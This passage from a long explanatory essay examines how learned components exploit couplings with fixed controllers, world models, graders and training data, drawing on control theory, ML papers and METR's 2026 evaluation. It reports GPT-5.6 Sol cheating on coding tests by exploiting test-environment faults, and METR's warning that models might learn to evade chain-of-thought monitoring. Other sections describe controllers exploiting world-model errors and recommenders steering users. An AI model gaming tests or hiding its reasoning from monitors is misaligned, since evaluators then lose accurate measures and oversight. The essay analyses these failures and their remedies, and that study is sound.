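Rohrs and colleagues agreed that richer inputs could help, but pointed out that some inputs that caused instability in their simulations already met the usual standard for richness. To help, the input has to vary at low frequencies and by enough to outweigh the disturbance. This limits Åström's remedy, since the operator of a working plant may not be free to keep varying its target.

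Later designs either relied on richer inputs or changed the adjustment rule. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare the changed rules to regularisation in machine learning, which discourages extreme weights. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) returned to Rohrs's example in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* and limited the size of the adapted parameter to 16.7. The rule slows the adjustment near the limit and prevents the parameter from exceeding it. With the varying target that had caused the instability, the system stayed bounded, but it became unstable again when they removed the limit.

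The limit contained the drift without removing its cause. After about 1,378 seconds, the parameter reached the edge of its permitted range and stayed there. Hussain and colleagues had to choose the limit carefully, because in this example a parameter above about 17.0 would make the system unstable. They calculated that boundary from the fast response, so the designer still has to know something about the dynamics the model leaves out. According to the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, the foundations date from the early 1980s, but how to obtain practically useful stability margins for adaptive systems remained an open problem.

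Rohrs's controller is a learned subsystem in a broad sense, since feedback shapes its parameters. But the drift in its parameters isn't leverage, because it doesn't reduce the error the controller is meant to reduce. Freezing the parameter early would have prevented the instability and left the tracking about as good. Adaptation can therefore make an unplanned coupling dangerous even when the coupling doesn't improve the controller's performance.

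### Hidden technical debt

Software components can share data as well as a physical process. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes the maintenance problems that build up around learned models. One of its principles is "changing anything changes everything". A learned model combines its inputs, so changing one can alter how the model uses all the others.

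For example, suppose a model estimates a temperature from two sensors that are equally noisy, with independent errors. The best weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If an engineer replaces the first sensor with one whose error has a quarter of the variance, retraining will move the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. The second sensor hasn't changed, but its weight has fallen by more than half. Sculley and colleagues also applied the principle to training settings and the choice of data.

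They also warned about undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without its maintainers knowing. Suppose the delivery robot has one, a maintenance program that reads the log of trip times and books a motor service when trips slow down, because slow trips used to mean a hot motor. When the planner switches to the cold-store route, trips get shorter and the program stops booking services, even though the motor is running hotter than before.

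The planner's engineers couldn't have taken the maintenance program into account, because they didn't know it was reading the log. Sculley and colleagues suggested access restrictions as one defence, since requests for access would show which programs use the data. The planner could also learn to use the coupling to avoid services. If each service takes the robot off the floor for an hour, training would favour routes with short trip times more strongly, because they prevent services as well as saving time on the road.

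### Interacting network controllers

Mobile networks now combine both kinds of coupling, since several controllers share equipment and respond to data that the others' actions have changed. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) surveys this field. One of its main examples is O-RAN, an open radio network design that lets independently developed control programs run at the same time. These programs can conflict directly or indirectly when they affect the same settings or measures of performance. Most existing safeguards use fixed rules, and may block an action or reverse it after performance has fallen.

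Belter and Głąbowski's main scenario is hypothetical. During a quiet period, an energy controller decides to switch off a carrier, one of the network's radio channels. The decision depends on traffic staying low and no other controller needing the carrier. A second controller then predicts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. The first decision was reasonable at the time, but its assumptions no longer hold. Belter and Głąbowski warn that uncoordinated control loops could oscillate or keep correcting each other's actions.

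They propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and checking them again before the network carries it out. In the scenario, a separate layer of software would reduce the carrier's power instead of switching it off. Assumptions are hard to extract from a neural network, so they suggest recording the conditions at the time of the decision and checking whether those have changed. There may be little time for this, because one class of O-RAN controller works on time scales between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. Their list of assumptions must also include the relevant coupling, which is difficult if nobody knows about it.

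When several controllers learn at once, each one's environment changes as the others' policies change, so an action that used to work may stop working. A controller could also learn to exploit another's fixed rule. Suppose the energy controller always switches off a carrier when its traffic falls below a threshold, and a learned capacity controller can move users between carriers. If the capacity controller's reward depends on spare capacity, it could learn to keep just enough traffic on each carrier to prevent the shutdown. The energy controller would still follow its rule, but the network would save less energy.

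### How far the comparison goes

The idea behind relative gain also applies to learned planners. Suppose the warehouse designer first sets the governor's threshold so high that the robot always travels at full speed on the direct route, and then lowers it to 70 °C. While the planner stays on the direct route, the change slows the robot and cools the motor. After retraining, the planner takes the cold-store route and the motor runs hot again, so the lower threshold ends up having almost no effect on the motor's temperature. An engineer who tests a safeguard only against the current planner measures the equivalent of the oven's gain of 2, but the gain after the planner adapts may be 0.5 or less.

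Shared state also matters with learned controllers, since a stored error or a log file can connect two parts whatever kind of controller uses it. Separating time scales is a less reliable safeguard. It helps with stability, and Rohrs and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive control was stable only if the unmodelled dynamics were much faster than the modelled ones. But the delivery robot's planner and governor already work on very different time scales, which probably makes the exploit easier to learn, because the governor has settled into a steady pattern long before the planner receives its score.

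The comparison fails in one important respect, because fixed loops are under no pressure to find advantageous couplings. Suppose the planner also chooses what speed to request, and the robot has to cross a 60-metre area where the planner must request 0.5 metres per second. For the 30 seconds before that, the governor holds the robot at 1 metre per second whether the planner requests 1 or 2. But requesting 2 leaves 30 metres of stored error, so in the simplified speed controller described above, the robot crosses the area in 60 seconds instead of 120. If the request were fixed, windup would depend on the number an engineer happened to choose. A planner rewarded for deliveries would tend to learn to request 2, even though the request doesn't affect the robot's speed at the time.

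This also limits what an engineer can learn by measuring coupling. Relative gain describes a process near the conditions in which it was measured, which is reasonable if the controllers keep the process there. An engineer who measured the coupling while the robot took the direct route would find none, because the draught doesn't affect the governor's sensor on that route. But training moves the robot to the one place where the coupling is strong. Methods that search a design for unplanned connections, such as sneak circuit analysis for wiring, don't require the robot to have been there, but they don't show which connections training would favour.

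Research on robust adaptive control has the same gap. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) compares unmodelled dynamics with the unfamiliar data a trained model encounters after deployment, and treats both as unforeseen disturbances. Limiting a parameter is a sensible defence against a disturbance because the disturbance doesn't change in response. The limit is weaker against a planner that is still being trained, since the planner may find another route within it.

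A fixed controller can also come from a search. An engineer who tries hundreds of settings in a plant and keeps the one with the highest measured output is doing by hand roughly what training does, and could end up with a setting that works only because it makes a sensor read wrong. The engineer is more likely to notice, though, because a person who looks at the motor can reject a setting for reasons that the measurement leaves out.

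## Influence through what an automatic component reads

The warehouse planner changed the temperature that the governor's rule received, but not the rule itself. If an automatic component computes its output as *f*(*x*), where *x* is whatever it reads, a learned subsystem can change the output by changing *x*, even if nobody can alter *f*. It can do this by altering the thing the component measures or by making the component measure something else.

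An obvious remedy for the robot is a second temperature sensor inside the motor, out of the draught. The extra sensor costs money and can break, and it helps only if no route cools both sensors while leaving the motor hot. World models, human beliefs and automatic graders have the same weakness, but protecting them tends to take more resources than adding a sensor.

### Training inside a learned simulator

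The classic example comes from *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that shares its title with the 2026 survey. They used a simple video game in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had three parts. One network compressed each frame of the game into 64 numbers. A second network used those numbers and the player's action to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Both networks learned from 10,000 games of random play. The third part was a controller with only 1,088 weights. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it by an evolutionary method, which tries many versions of the weights and produces new versions similar to the best ones. They trained the controller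 entirely in the predicted game, then moved it to the real one. The world model's weights stayed fixed during this training, so the controller could affect the model's predictions only through the actions the model read.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the predicted monsters from firing. Sometimes its movements made a fireball disappear as it began to form, which can't happen in the real game. The world model had learned from random play, and the controller's movements led to situations where the model's predictions were wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

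Ha and Schmidhuber thought this was easier because the controller could read the world model's hidden state, the numbers that the model carries from one step to the next. They compared this to giving a player the game engine's entire memory instead of just the screen. The controller's only output was the player's movement, but the world model took that movement as input, so the controller had indirect control over a state that it could also read.

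Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to add randomness to the simulator. The world model produces a probability distribution over what could happen next, and a setting called the temperature determines how widely the simulator samples from it. At a low temperature, the simulator nearly always picks the most likely continuation. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

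| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random movement scored 210 in the real game, and the best entry on a public leaderboard scored 820. At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored nearly perfectly in the simulator but slightly worse than random movement in the real game.

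The result at temperature 0.10 isn't evidence of leverage, because the predicted monsters failed to fire whatever the player did, so almost any controller would have scored well. The disappearing fireballs are better evidence, because whether they disappeared depended on how the controller moved.

Randomness helps because an exploit may need several predictions in a row to come out a certain way. If it needs ten, and each comes out that way 99 per cent of the time, the exploit works in about 90 per cent of attempts, but at 80 per cent each, it works in only about 11 per cent. Dodging is less fragile because a player who responds to the fireballs can cope with different sequences of them.

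Raising the temperature also makes the simulator harder than the real game, and the player sometimes dies in it for no visible reason. At a temperature of 1.30, the real score fell to 753, barely enough to solve the task, although it varied much less from game to game. The simulated score fell with every increase in temperature, so it can't be used to choose the best one. Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find that 1.15 worked best.

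Another remedy is to withhold the hidden state, but the paper's car-racing experiment suggests that this would hurt performance. The controller, which trained in the real game, scored 632 when it received only the compressed current frame and 906 when it also received the hidden state. The task requires 900. The hidden state contains information about what is likely to happen next, which is useful for ordinary driving as well as for exploiting the world model's errors. Without it, the controller could still influence the world model, because its actions would still be among the model's inputs. Withholding the hidden state would probably only make the model's errors harder to find.

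### Searching for plans in a learned model

When an agent searches a world model for a good plan while it is acting, the search has the same effect as training, because it keeps whatever scores well. If *a* is a plan, the predicted cost is

*ĉ*(*a*) = *c*(*a*) + *e*(*a*),

where *c* is the true cost and *e* is the model's error. A search for the lowest *ĉ* favours good plans, but it also favours plans whose cost the model badly underestimates. If a sound plan costs 2 and the model predicts 2, while a useless plan costs 10 and the model predicts 1, the planner picks the useless one.

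In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied planners that use gradients to adjust each action to lower the predicted distance to the goal. In a maze task, the gap between the true and predicted distances grew as the planner worked. They found almost no gap with the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best few, samples new ones around those, and repeats. They concluded that sampling appeared more robust to model errors.

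This robustness seems to depend on the task. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran a sampling planner and carried out its current plan after every round of search. In the same maze task, with the same kind of world model, longer searches did no harm. But in a task where the agent has to pass through a door in a wall, the success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plans failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, they failed on at most 8 per cent.

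The highest figures come from the wall task, and Tian and colleagues traced them to a mistake in the data. The stored positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it moved in the images. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would carry the agent, and the planner chose actions that were too large. After they retrained the model on corrected positions, the cross-entropy planner's loss fell from 52 per cent of the problems it had solved to 5 per cent. The 52 per cent is therefore a poor guide to planners in general. The case does show that a search can find an error that ordinary validation misses, since the model's validation error had looked normal. The loss was 16 per cent in a cube-moving task, even though nearly all the planned actions stayed within the range of the training data.

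Planning can also fail when the planner isn't exploiting an error in the model. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that score the end of a long plan but carry out only its beginning before planning again. On two standard tasks, they fixed the problem by scoring the plan at the point where execution stops. An engineer would need to rule out this kind of mismatch before blaming the model's errors.

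Tian and colleagues also tested whether the model's own predictions could identify the bad plans. On the wall task, the predicted cost scored 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This was as expected, because the search had already selected plans with good predictions. They added a small second network, trained on recorded data to infer actions from pairs of successive states. This network infers actions from the world model's predicted states, and the planner penalises a plan if the inferred actions differ from the planned ones. Success on the wall task rose from 39 to 76 per cent.

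The check added only 0.2 to 3.1 per cent to planning time, but it brought no significant gain for planners that had rarely lost problems. In one object-pushing task, the success rate was 52 per cent with the check and 67 per cent without it. The check isn't fully independent, since it reads predicted states that the planner can influence. Even with the check, the planner on the wall task still lost 10 per cent of the problems it had solved.

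Looking at the real world more often can work about as well. When the planner on the wall task searched for only 10 rounds, acted, and then planned again from where it ended up, it reached 88 per cent without the check and 89 per cent with it. This is a good remedy when a bad first plan does no lasting harm.

Agrawal and colleagues tried to repair the model itself. One method retrains it on what really happens when the agent carries out the planner's actions, but this requires a simulator and didn't improve their gradient-based planner. Retraining on deliberately disturbed data worked better, and the gradient-based planner then matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time.

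### Choosing what to look at

People also predict what they will see next, and they can influence their predictions by choosing where to look. In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and theories of the brain, uses this to explain motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach conclusions one would like to be true. He argues that the brain's world model learns from prediction errors, whether the news is good or bad. Someone who opens an empty wallet comes to believe it is empty, however much they wish it were full.

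A person's decisions determine which evidence their world model receives. In Byrnes's example, someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories and avoid thinking about how they chose them. Their world model then automatically learns the belief from what they read, so the belief remains after they stop reading.

Byrnes gives a more detailed model of how this could happen while someone is thinking. It relies on valence, a signal in the brain that reflects how appealing a thought is. People tend to continue with thoughts that have positive valence and abandon those with negative valence. Byrnes also assumes that the valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts.

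Suppose someone wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how. They keep the ending in mind, "and then the coconut will be open", and try different beginnings. Every attempt includes that appealing ending. With invented numbers, if the ending contributes +3 and the effort of considering a half-formed idea contributes −1, each attempt has a valence of +2. So the person keeps trying until they find a plan that fits what they know about coconuts.

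Suppose the person has designed a widget and wants to think of reasons it might fail. They keep in mind the ending "and then the widget will fail", which would mean embarrassment and a lot more work. If this contributes −3, each attempt has a valence of −4, so the person gives up early or never starts. They therefore consider very few possible failures, even though their world model could assess each one fairly. Byrnes thinks this is why organisations use red teams, separate groups of people whose job is to find flaws and who therefore want to find them.

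But a short search causes a false belief only if the person treats it as a thorough one. Suppose the widget has a 50 per cent chance of containing a flaw, and each minute of searching has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a flaw if there is one. If the person finds nothing, the probability of a flaw is still about 37 per cent after five minutes, and about 4 per cent after 30. Byrnes's account therefore holds only if the world model also makes too little allowance for how the person selected the evidence. His political example includes this condition, because the person avoids thinking about what they are doing, but the widget example leaves it implicit.

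Byrnes raises one counterexample himself. A parent whose child is late coming home may imagine one disaster after another without wanting any of them. He attributes this to involuntary attention, which works like an itch. The parent may drop each unpleasant thought, but the anxiety keeps their attention on the same subject, so the next thought is just as unpleasant. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves the theory with two mechanisms with opposite effects. Without a separate way to tell which one is operating, the theory could explain nearly any pattern of thinking. A commenter on the post argued that the brain mainly works to prevent bad outcomes, which would make the anxious parent a typical case.

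Another commenter doubted that the bias is as fundamental as Byrnes thinks, suggesting that an AI system could change how it evaluates thoughts while it looks for flaws, so that imagining a failure wouldn't discourage it from continuing. Byrnes replied, without much confidence, that this probably wouldn't work, because an agent may need to plan and look for flaws at the same time, and it has to decide how much time to give each.

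His account also implies that the bias should be weaker where mistakes hurt the person who makes them. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they will get wet if they are wrong. A false political belief usually does little harm to the person who holds it. Byrnes recommends making it less unpleasant to be wrong and more rewarding to look for mistakes. A red team is closer to an independent sensor, but it takes up the time of people who could be doing something else.

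A more drastic remedy would be to prevent the planner from choosing what to read or think about. Byrnes argues that an AI system built this way would be less competent, and he doubts it could do innovative science at a human level. He offers little support for that doubt beyond finding the alternative hard to believe. The general loss of competence is easier to explain, because a learner that can't choose its evidence will spend much of its time on things it already knows.

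### Rival accounts of motivated reasoning

In *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026), motives act at a later stage. Unconscious inference first weighs the evidence without bias, and a second process then selects whichever belief has the highest expected value. Let P(*H* | *O*) be the probability of hypothesis *H* after observation *O*, and let *V*(*A*, *H*) be the value of accepting hypothesis *A* when *H* is true. The value of accepting *A* is then

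*V*(*A*) = Σ *V*(*A*, *H*) P(*H* | *O*),

where the sum runs over the possible hypotheses. In one of Rigoli's examples, the evidence gives climate change a probability of 0.2. Accepting it is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If accepting the opposite view is worth only 2, the person will consciously believe in climate change, even though their unconscious estimate makes it unlikely. They don't have to avoid any evidence, because the motive acts on the result of the inference instead of its input.

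A 2009 experiment by Harris and colleagues, which Rigoli describes, seems to fit Rigoli's account better than Byrnes's. Participants read about a child picking apples in an orchard where some of the apples were poisonous, and estimated how likely the child was to pick a poisonous one. Their estimates were higher when the child's father could respond by building a fence. Participants couldn't look for different evidence, although they may have paid attention to different parts of the story. The versions of the story differed in how bad the consequences of too low an estimate would be.

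Evidence for simple wishful thinking is mixed, according to the reviews that Rigoli cites. This is a problem for theories in which people always overestimate the chance of what they want, but less of a problem for Byrnes's account, which predicts the strongest bias where people control their evidence and don't suffer from their mistakes.

Rigoli's paper is theoretical, and he acknowledges that many researchers doubt whether motives affect beliefs much. He lists Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, among the sceptics. Their review emphasises that measuring a bias requires a model of what an optimal reasoner would conclude. In the widget example, for instance, being 63 per cent confident that the design is sound would be reasonable after five minutes but far too cautious after thirty.

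Another theory is that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more convincingly. The blog post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* objects that many everyday cases don't seem social, such as when someone playing a computer game at 10 pm decides that going to bed half an hour late won't matter. This doesn't refute the theory, because a tendency that evolved for dealing with other people could also appear when someone is alone, but Byrnes's mechanism doesn't require an audience.

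### Graders that read an agent's work

A grader reads what an agent produces, so the agent has to be able to influence the grader's input. For a programming task, the grader may be a set of tests that the agent's program passes or fails. Writing a program that works is inside the intended interface and getting a pass in some other way is outside it, but the agent can do either through the same file.

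METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the estimated time a person would need, not how long the model runs. The test set contains over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

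METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task didn't allow. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
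|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same attempts can give different results depending on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and passes the other four by cheating. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 70 per cent if the evaluator counts it as success, and 50 per cent if the evaluator discards those four attempts. Tasks of this length would then be beyond the model's time horizon, within it or exactly at it, respectively.

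Each treatment has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success assumes that a pass demonstrates the skill being tested, which the cheating puts in doubt. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Undetected cheating would also raise the estimate under the usual method. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of the state of the art.

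Even if the tests applied their rules correctly on every attempt, a pass could now mean either that the model had solved the task or that it had cheated. METR could not tell which from the passes alone, so it also needed evidence of how the model had obtained them.

METR's results don't show how the model acquired this behaviour. Training may have rewarded something similar, but METR also thinks the prompts and exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The results are therefore good evidence of influence over a grader, but calling that influence leverage would require evidence about the training. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

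One remedy is to keep the tests and the expected answers where the agent can't reach them. But programmers normally use tests to find their own mistakes, so an agent with less access may do worse at honest work. The evaluation would also be less like the job it is supposed to represent.

Random inspections are another possibility, especially when the grader supplies a training reward. Suppose a pass earns 1, an honest attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and a person inspects a random 10 per cent of passes and always recognises cheating. If the penalty is *P*, cheating earns 0.9 − 0.1*P* on average. Honest work earns 0.3, so it earns more than cheating only if *P* is above 6. Inspecting half of the passes would lower the necessary penalty to 0.4, but would take five times as much work. Real inspectors also miss some cheating, and the penalty favours cheating that they can't detect.

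An evaluator can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. METR had access to this for GPT-5.6 Sol and praised OpenAI for not training against it, because such training could lead a model to conceal its intentions. OpenAI gives up one way of discouraging bad behaviour, but keeps a source of evidence that training hasn't shaped directly. METR warned that if later models show less bad behaviour, they may have learned to evade the monitoring. It said that ordinary testing before release can't settle whether they have, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

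## Influence through what a component learns from

The governor applied the same rule however the planner drove. Suppose the designer replaces it with a learned governor, which predicts the motor's temperature from the robot's load and speed and lowers the speed limit when the prediction passes 70 °C. The learned governor retrains every night on the day's sensor readings. If the robot keeps driving past the cold store, the readings stay low, and the governor learns to predict temperatures below 70 °C even at full speed. If someone then shuts the cold store's door, the governor will keep allowing full speed until it retrains on warmer readings.

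A component that learns computes *f*(*x*, *w*) instead of *f*(*x*), where the weights *w* depend on past data. Changing *x* alters one output, but changing the data alters *w* and so affects later outputs, including those for inputs nobody interfered with.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

This kind of influence often arises without anyone seeking it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also undermine itself. In hospital records, patients with asthma had a lower risk from pneumonia, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Krueger and colleagues point out that treating these patients less aggressively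 because of their low predicted risk would harm them.

The usual response is to retrain the model on newer data. But the new model changes the outcomes again, so it isn't obvious that repeated retraining ever produces a stable model.

Suppose an online shop forecasts the daily orders for a product and promotes products with high forecasts. Orders for this product are 10 plus half the forecast, and each new forecast equals the orders that followed the last one. If the first forecast is 0, the shop gets 10 orders, so the next forecast is 10. Later forecasts are 15, 17.5 and so on, halving the distance from 20 each time. They settle at 20 because a forecast of 20 leads to 20 orders.

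Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. In the shop, the only parameter is the forecast, and raising it by 1 raises orders by 0.5, so ε is 0.5. The symbols γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The slope of the loss is the rate at which the error changes as a parameter changes, and training moves the parameters toward the point where the slope is zero. The slope changes by at least γ when a parameter changes by one unit, and by at most β when the data change by one unit.

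For a forecast θ and an outcome *y*, the squared error is (*y* − θ)² and its slope is 2(θ − *y*). Changing either θ or *y* by 1 changes the slope by 2, so γ and β are both 2 and their ratio is 1. Since 0.5 is less than 1, the forecasts settle.

The proof follows the effect of one change through a round of retraining. If the parameters move by a distance *d*, the data shift by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope by at most βε*d*. The best parameters for the new data are then at most (εβ/γ)*d* from the previous best. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each move is smaller than the one before. If orders were instead 10 plus 1.5 times the forecast, the forecasts would run 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing.

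Retraining can also fail to settle when the outcome changes abruptly with the forecast. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. With each retraining, the forecast switches between 1 and 0, and it is wrong every time.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this kind of feedback made economic forecasting impossible. A 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, describes a reply from the 1950s. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that at least one forecast will come true after publication if the outcome stays within a fixed range and responds to the forecast without jumps. Their result shows that such a forecast exists, while the condition on ε also guarantees that retraining will find it.

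The guarantee is harder to apply to neural networks, because it requires the loss to curve upward by at least γ in every direction, and a neural network's loss generally doesn't. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* assumes that the data respond smoothly to the model's predictions instead of to its parameters. This seems more natural, since a loan applicant reacts to the bank's decision and not to the weights behind it. Models that generate text or images have a similar problem when their output ends up in later training data. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, researchers have proved that retraining settles in this case too, if the share of generated data is small enough.

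### Learning and steering

When the shop's forecast reaches 20, it matches the orders exactly, and an auditor who compared the two would find no error. But there would be only 10 orders without the promotion, so the forecast causes half of the demand it predicts.

The shop's forecaster gains nothing from the extra orders, so this isn't leverage. Retraining takes the latest data as given and fits them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate this from a second way of reducing error. Let R(θ, *D*) be the expected error of a model θ on data *D*, let *D*(θ) be the data that result from using θ, and let φ be the model now in use. Then

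R(θ, *D*(θ)) = R(θ, *D*(φ)) + [R(θ, *D*(θ)) − R(θ, *D*(φ))].

The first term on the right is the new model's error on today's data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracketed term is the change in error from changing the data, which they call steering.

A coin whose bias depends on the forecast, an example from Perdomo and colleagues with numbers added here, shows the difference. If the forecaster announces a probability of heads of 0.5 + θ, the true probability becomes 0.7 + 0.2θ. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the announced and true probabilities are both 0.75 and the expected squared error is 0.1875. But announcing about 0.83 would lower the error to 0.183. The true probability would be only about 0.77, so the forecast would be too high, but the coin would be more predictable, which would lower the error by more than the inaccurate forecast would raise it.

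Ordinary retraining never reaches the better forecast. If the forecaster announced 0.83, the next round of data would contain 77 per cent heads, and retraining would move the forecast back towards 0.75. A procedure that tried different forecasts in use and kept the one with the lowest error would settle near 0.83. The influence would then be leverage, because the procedure would have selected the exaggeration for its effect on the coin. The reduction in error is small in this example. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the model that retraining settles on is close to the one with the lowest error in use when the data depend only weakly on the model.

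Checking whether forecasts come true doesn't reveal how much steering occurred or whether it helped. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can meet a demanding standard of calibration on the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible error. Calibration means that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. In the extreme case where an event always happens with exactly the probability the forecaster announces, every announcement is perfectly calibrated. But announcing 50 per cent gives an expected squared error of 0.25, while announcing 0 or 100 per cent gives none.

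### When training rewards changing the data

In the prediction task described earlier, Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer training loop could make a learner use a trick that it did not use when trained by gradient descent alone. Their term for a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour is auto-induced distributional shift. Their second test, based on the prisoner's dilemma, makes the conflict between present and future reward easier to see. In each round, a learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its choice in the previous round.

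| Previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1, so a learner that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The designer wants a learner that considers only the current reward, because it would have no incentive to change its future circumstances. Defecting is therefore the intended behaviour in this test, and cooperating is a failure.

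Learners trained only on the current reward nearly always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added the same outer loop as before, which copies the most successful learners, and in large populations the learners often cooperated. This failure was more common when the loop copied learners more often. It was also more common in larger populations, which were more likely to contain an unusual learner that did well by cooperating.

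The outer loop can reward a learner for investments that pay off before the next round of copying. This can't fully explain the cooperation, because learners also cooperated when the loop compared them after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because policies usually change slowly. A learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it is receiving the benefit of its own earlier choice when the loop compares it with the others.

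Separate experiments tested the two explanations. In the first, a different outer loop adjusted learners to increase their total reward over several rounds. This also produced cooperation, but not when the loop counted only one round. The second experiment used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it, without an outer loop. If a learner mostly repeats its actions, it mostly compares cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, with defecting after defection, which earns −0.5. It can therefore attribute a benefit of its previous choice to its current one. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner came to cooperate most of the time. This required a specially chosen starting state and an artificial first memory, and without them the learner always defected. The result shows that this error is possible, but gives little idea of how common it would be.

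The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between parallel copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates still gives up 0.5, but another learner moves into its place and collects the benefit of 1, so the outer loop is less likely to copy the one that cooperated. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time when there were only 10 of them and copying happened after every round. Swapping also prevented the Q-learning failures.

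Swapping was much less effective in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increases their interest in that type, and users return more often if they are interested in what they see. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click. It can predict clicks more accurately by learning what users like, but also by strengthening their interests or by keeping the users who are easiest to predict.

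The network changed its audience even without an outer loop, because the simulation was built to allow this. With the loop, predictions became accurate sooner, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. To check whether better predictions alone explained this, Krueger and colleagues compared learners at the same accuracy. The outer loop was associated with more drift above 60 per cent accuracy, but with less at low accuracy. They concluded that only fairly strong learners could exploit the opportunity to change their audience. The comparison is imperfect because an audience with narrower interests is easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the drift.

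Swapping learners between copies of the news service did not significantly change the drift when the outer loop was on. Without the loop, swapping mainly hindered learning. The copies start with the same users but develop different audiences, so a prediction that suits one copy may be wrong in another. Krueger and colleagues had expected this to make swapping unsuitable here. A real company would face the same difficulty, since it can't give each version of its recommender an identical, isolated population of users.

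These experiments used small learners in simple simulations, so they don't show how strong the incentive is in a modern recommender or language model, but the conditions for it do exist. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how people change what they ask a language model to do as they learn what it can do. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 per cent of coding requests and 50 per cent of legal ones. If coding requests grow from 50 to 80 per cent of the total, the overall success rate rises from 70 to 82 per cent, though the model is no better at either task. A company that kept whichever version scored best in live use could therefore select a model partly for attracting easier requests. The paper discusses the problem this shift creates for evaluation, and does not test whether training exploits it.

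### Models that know about their training

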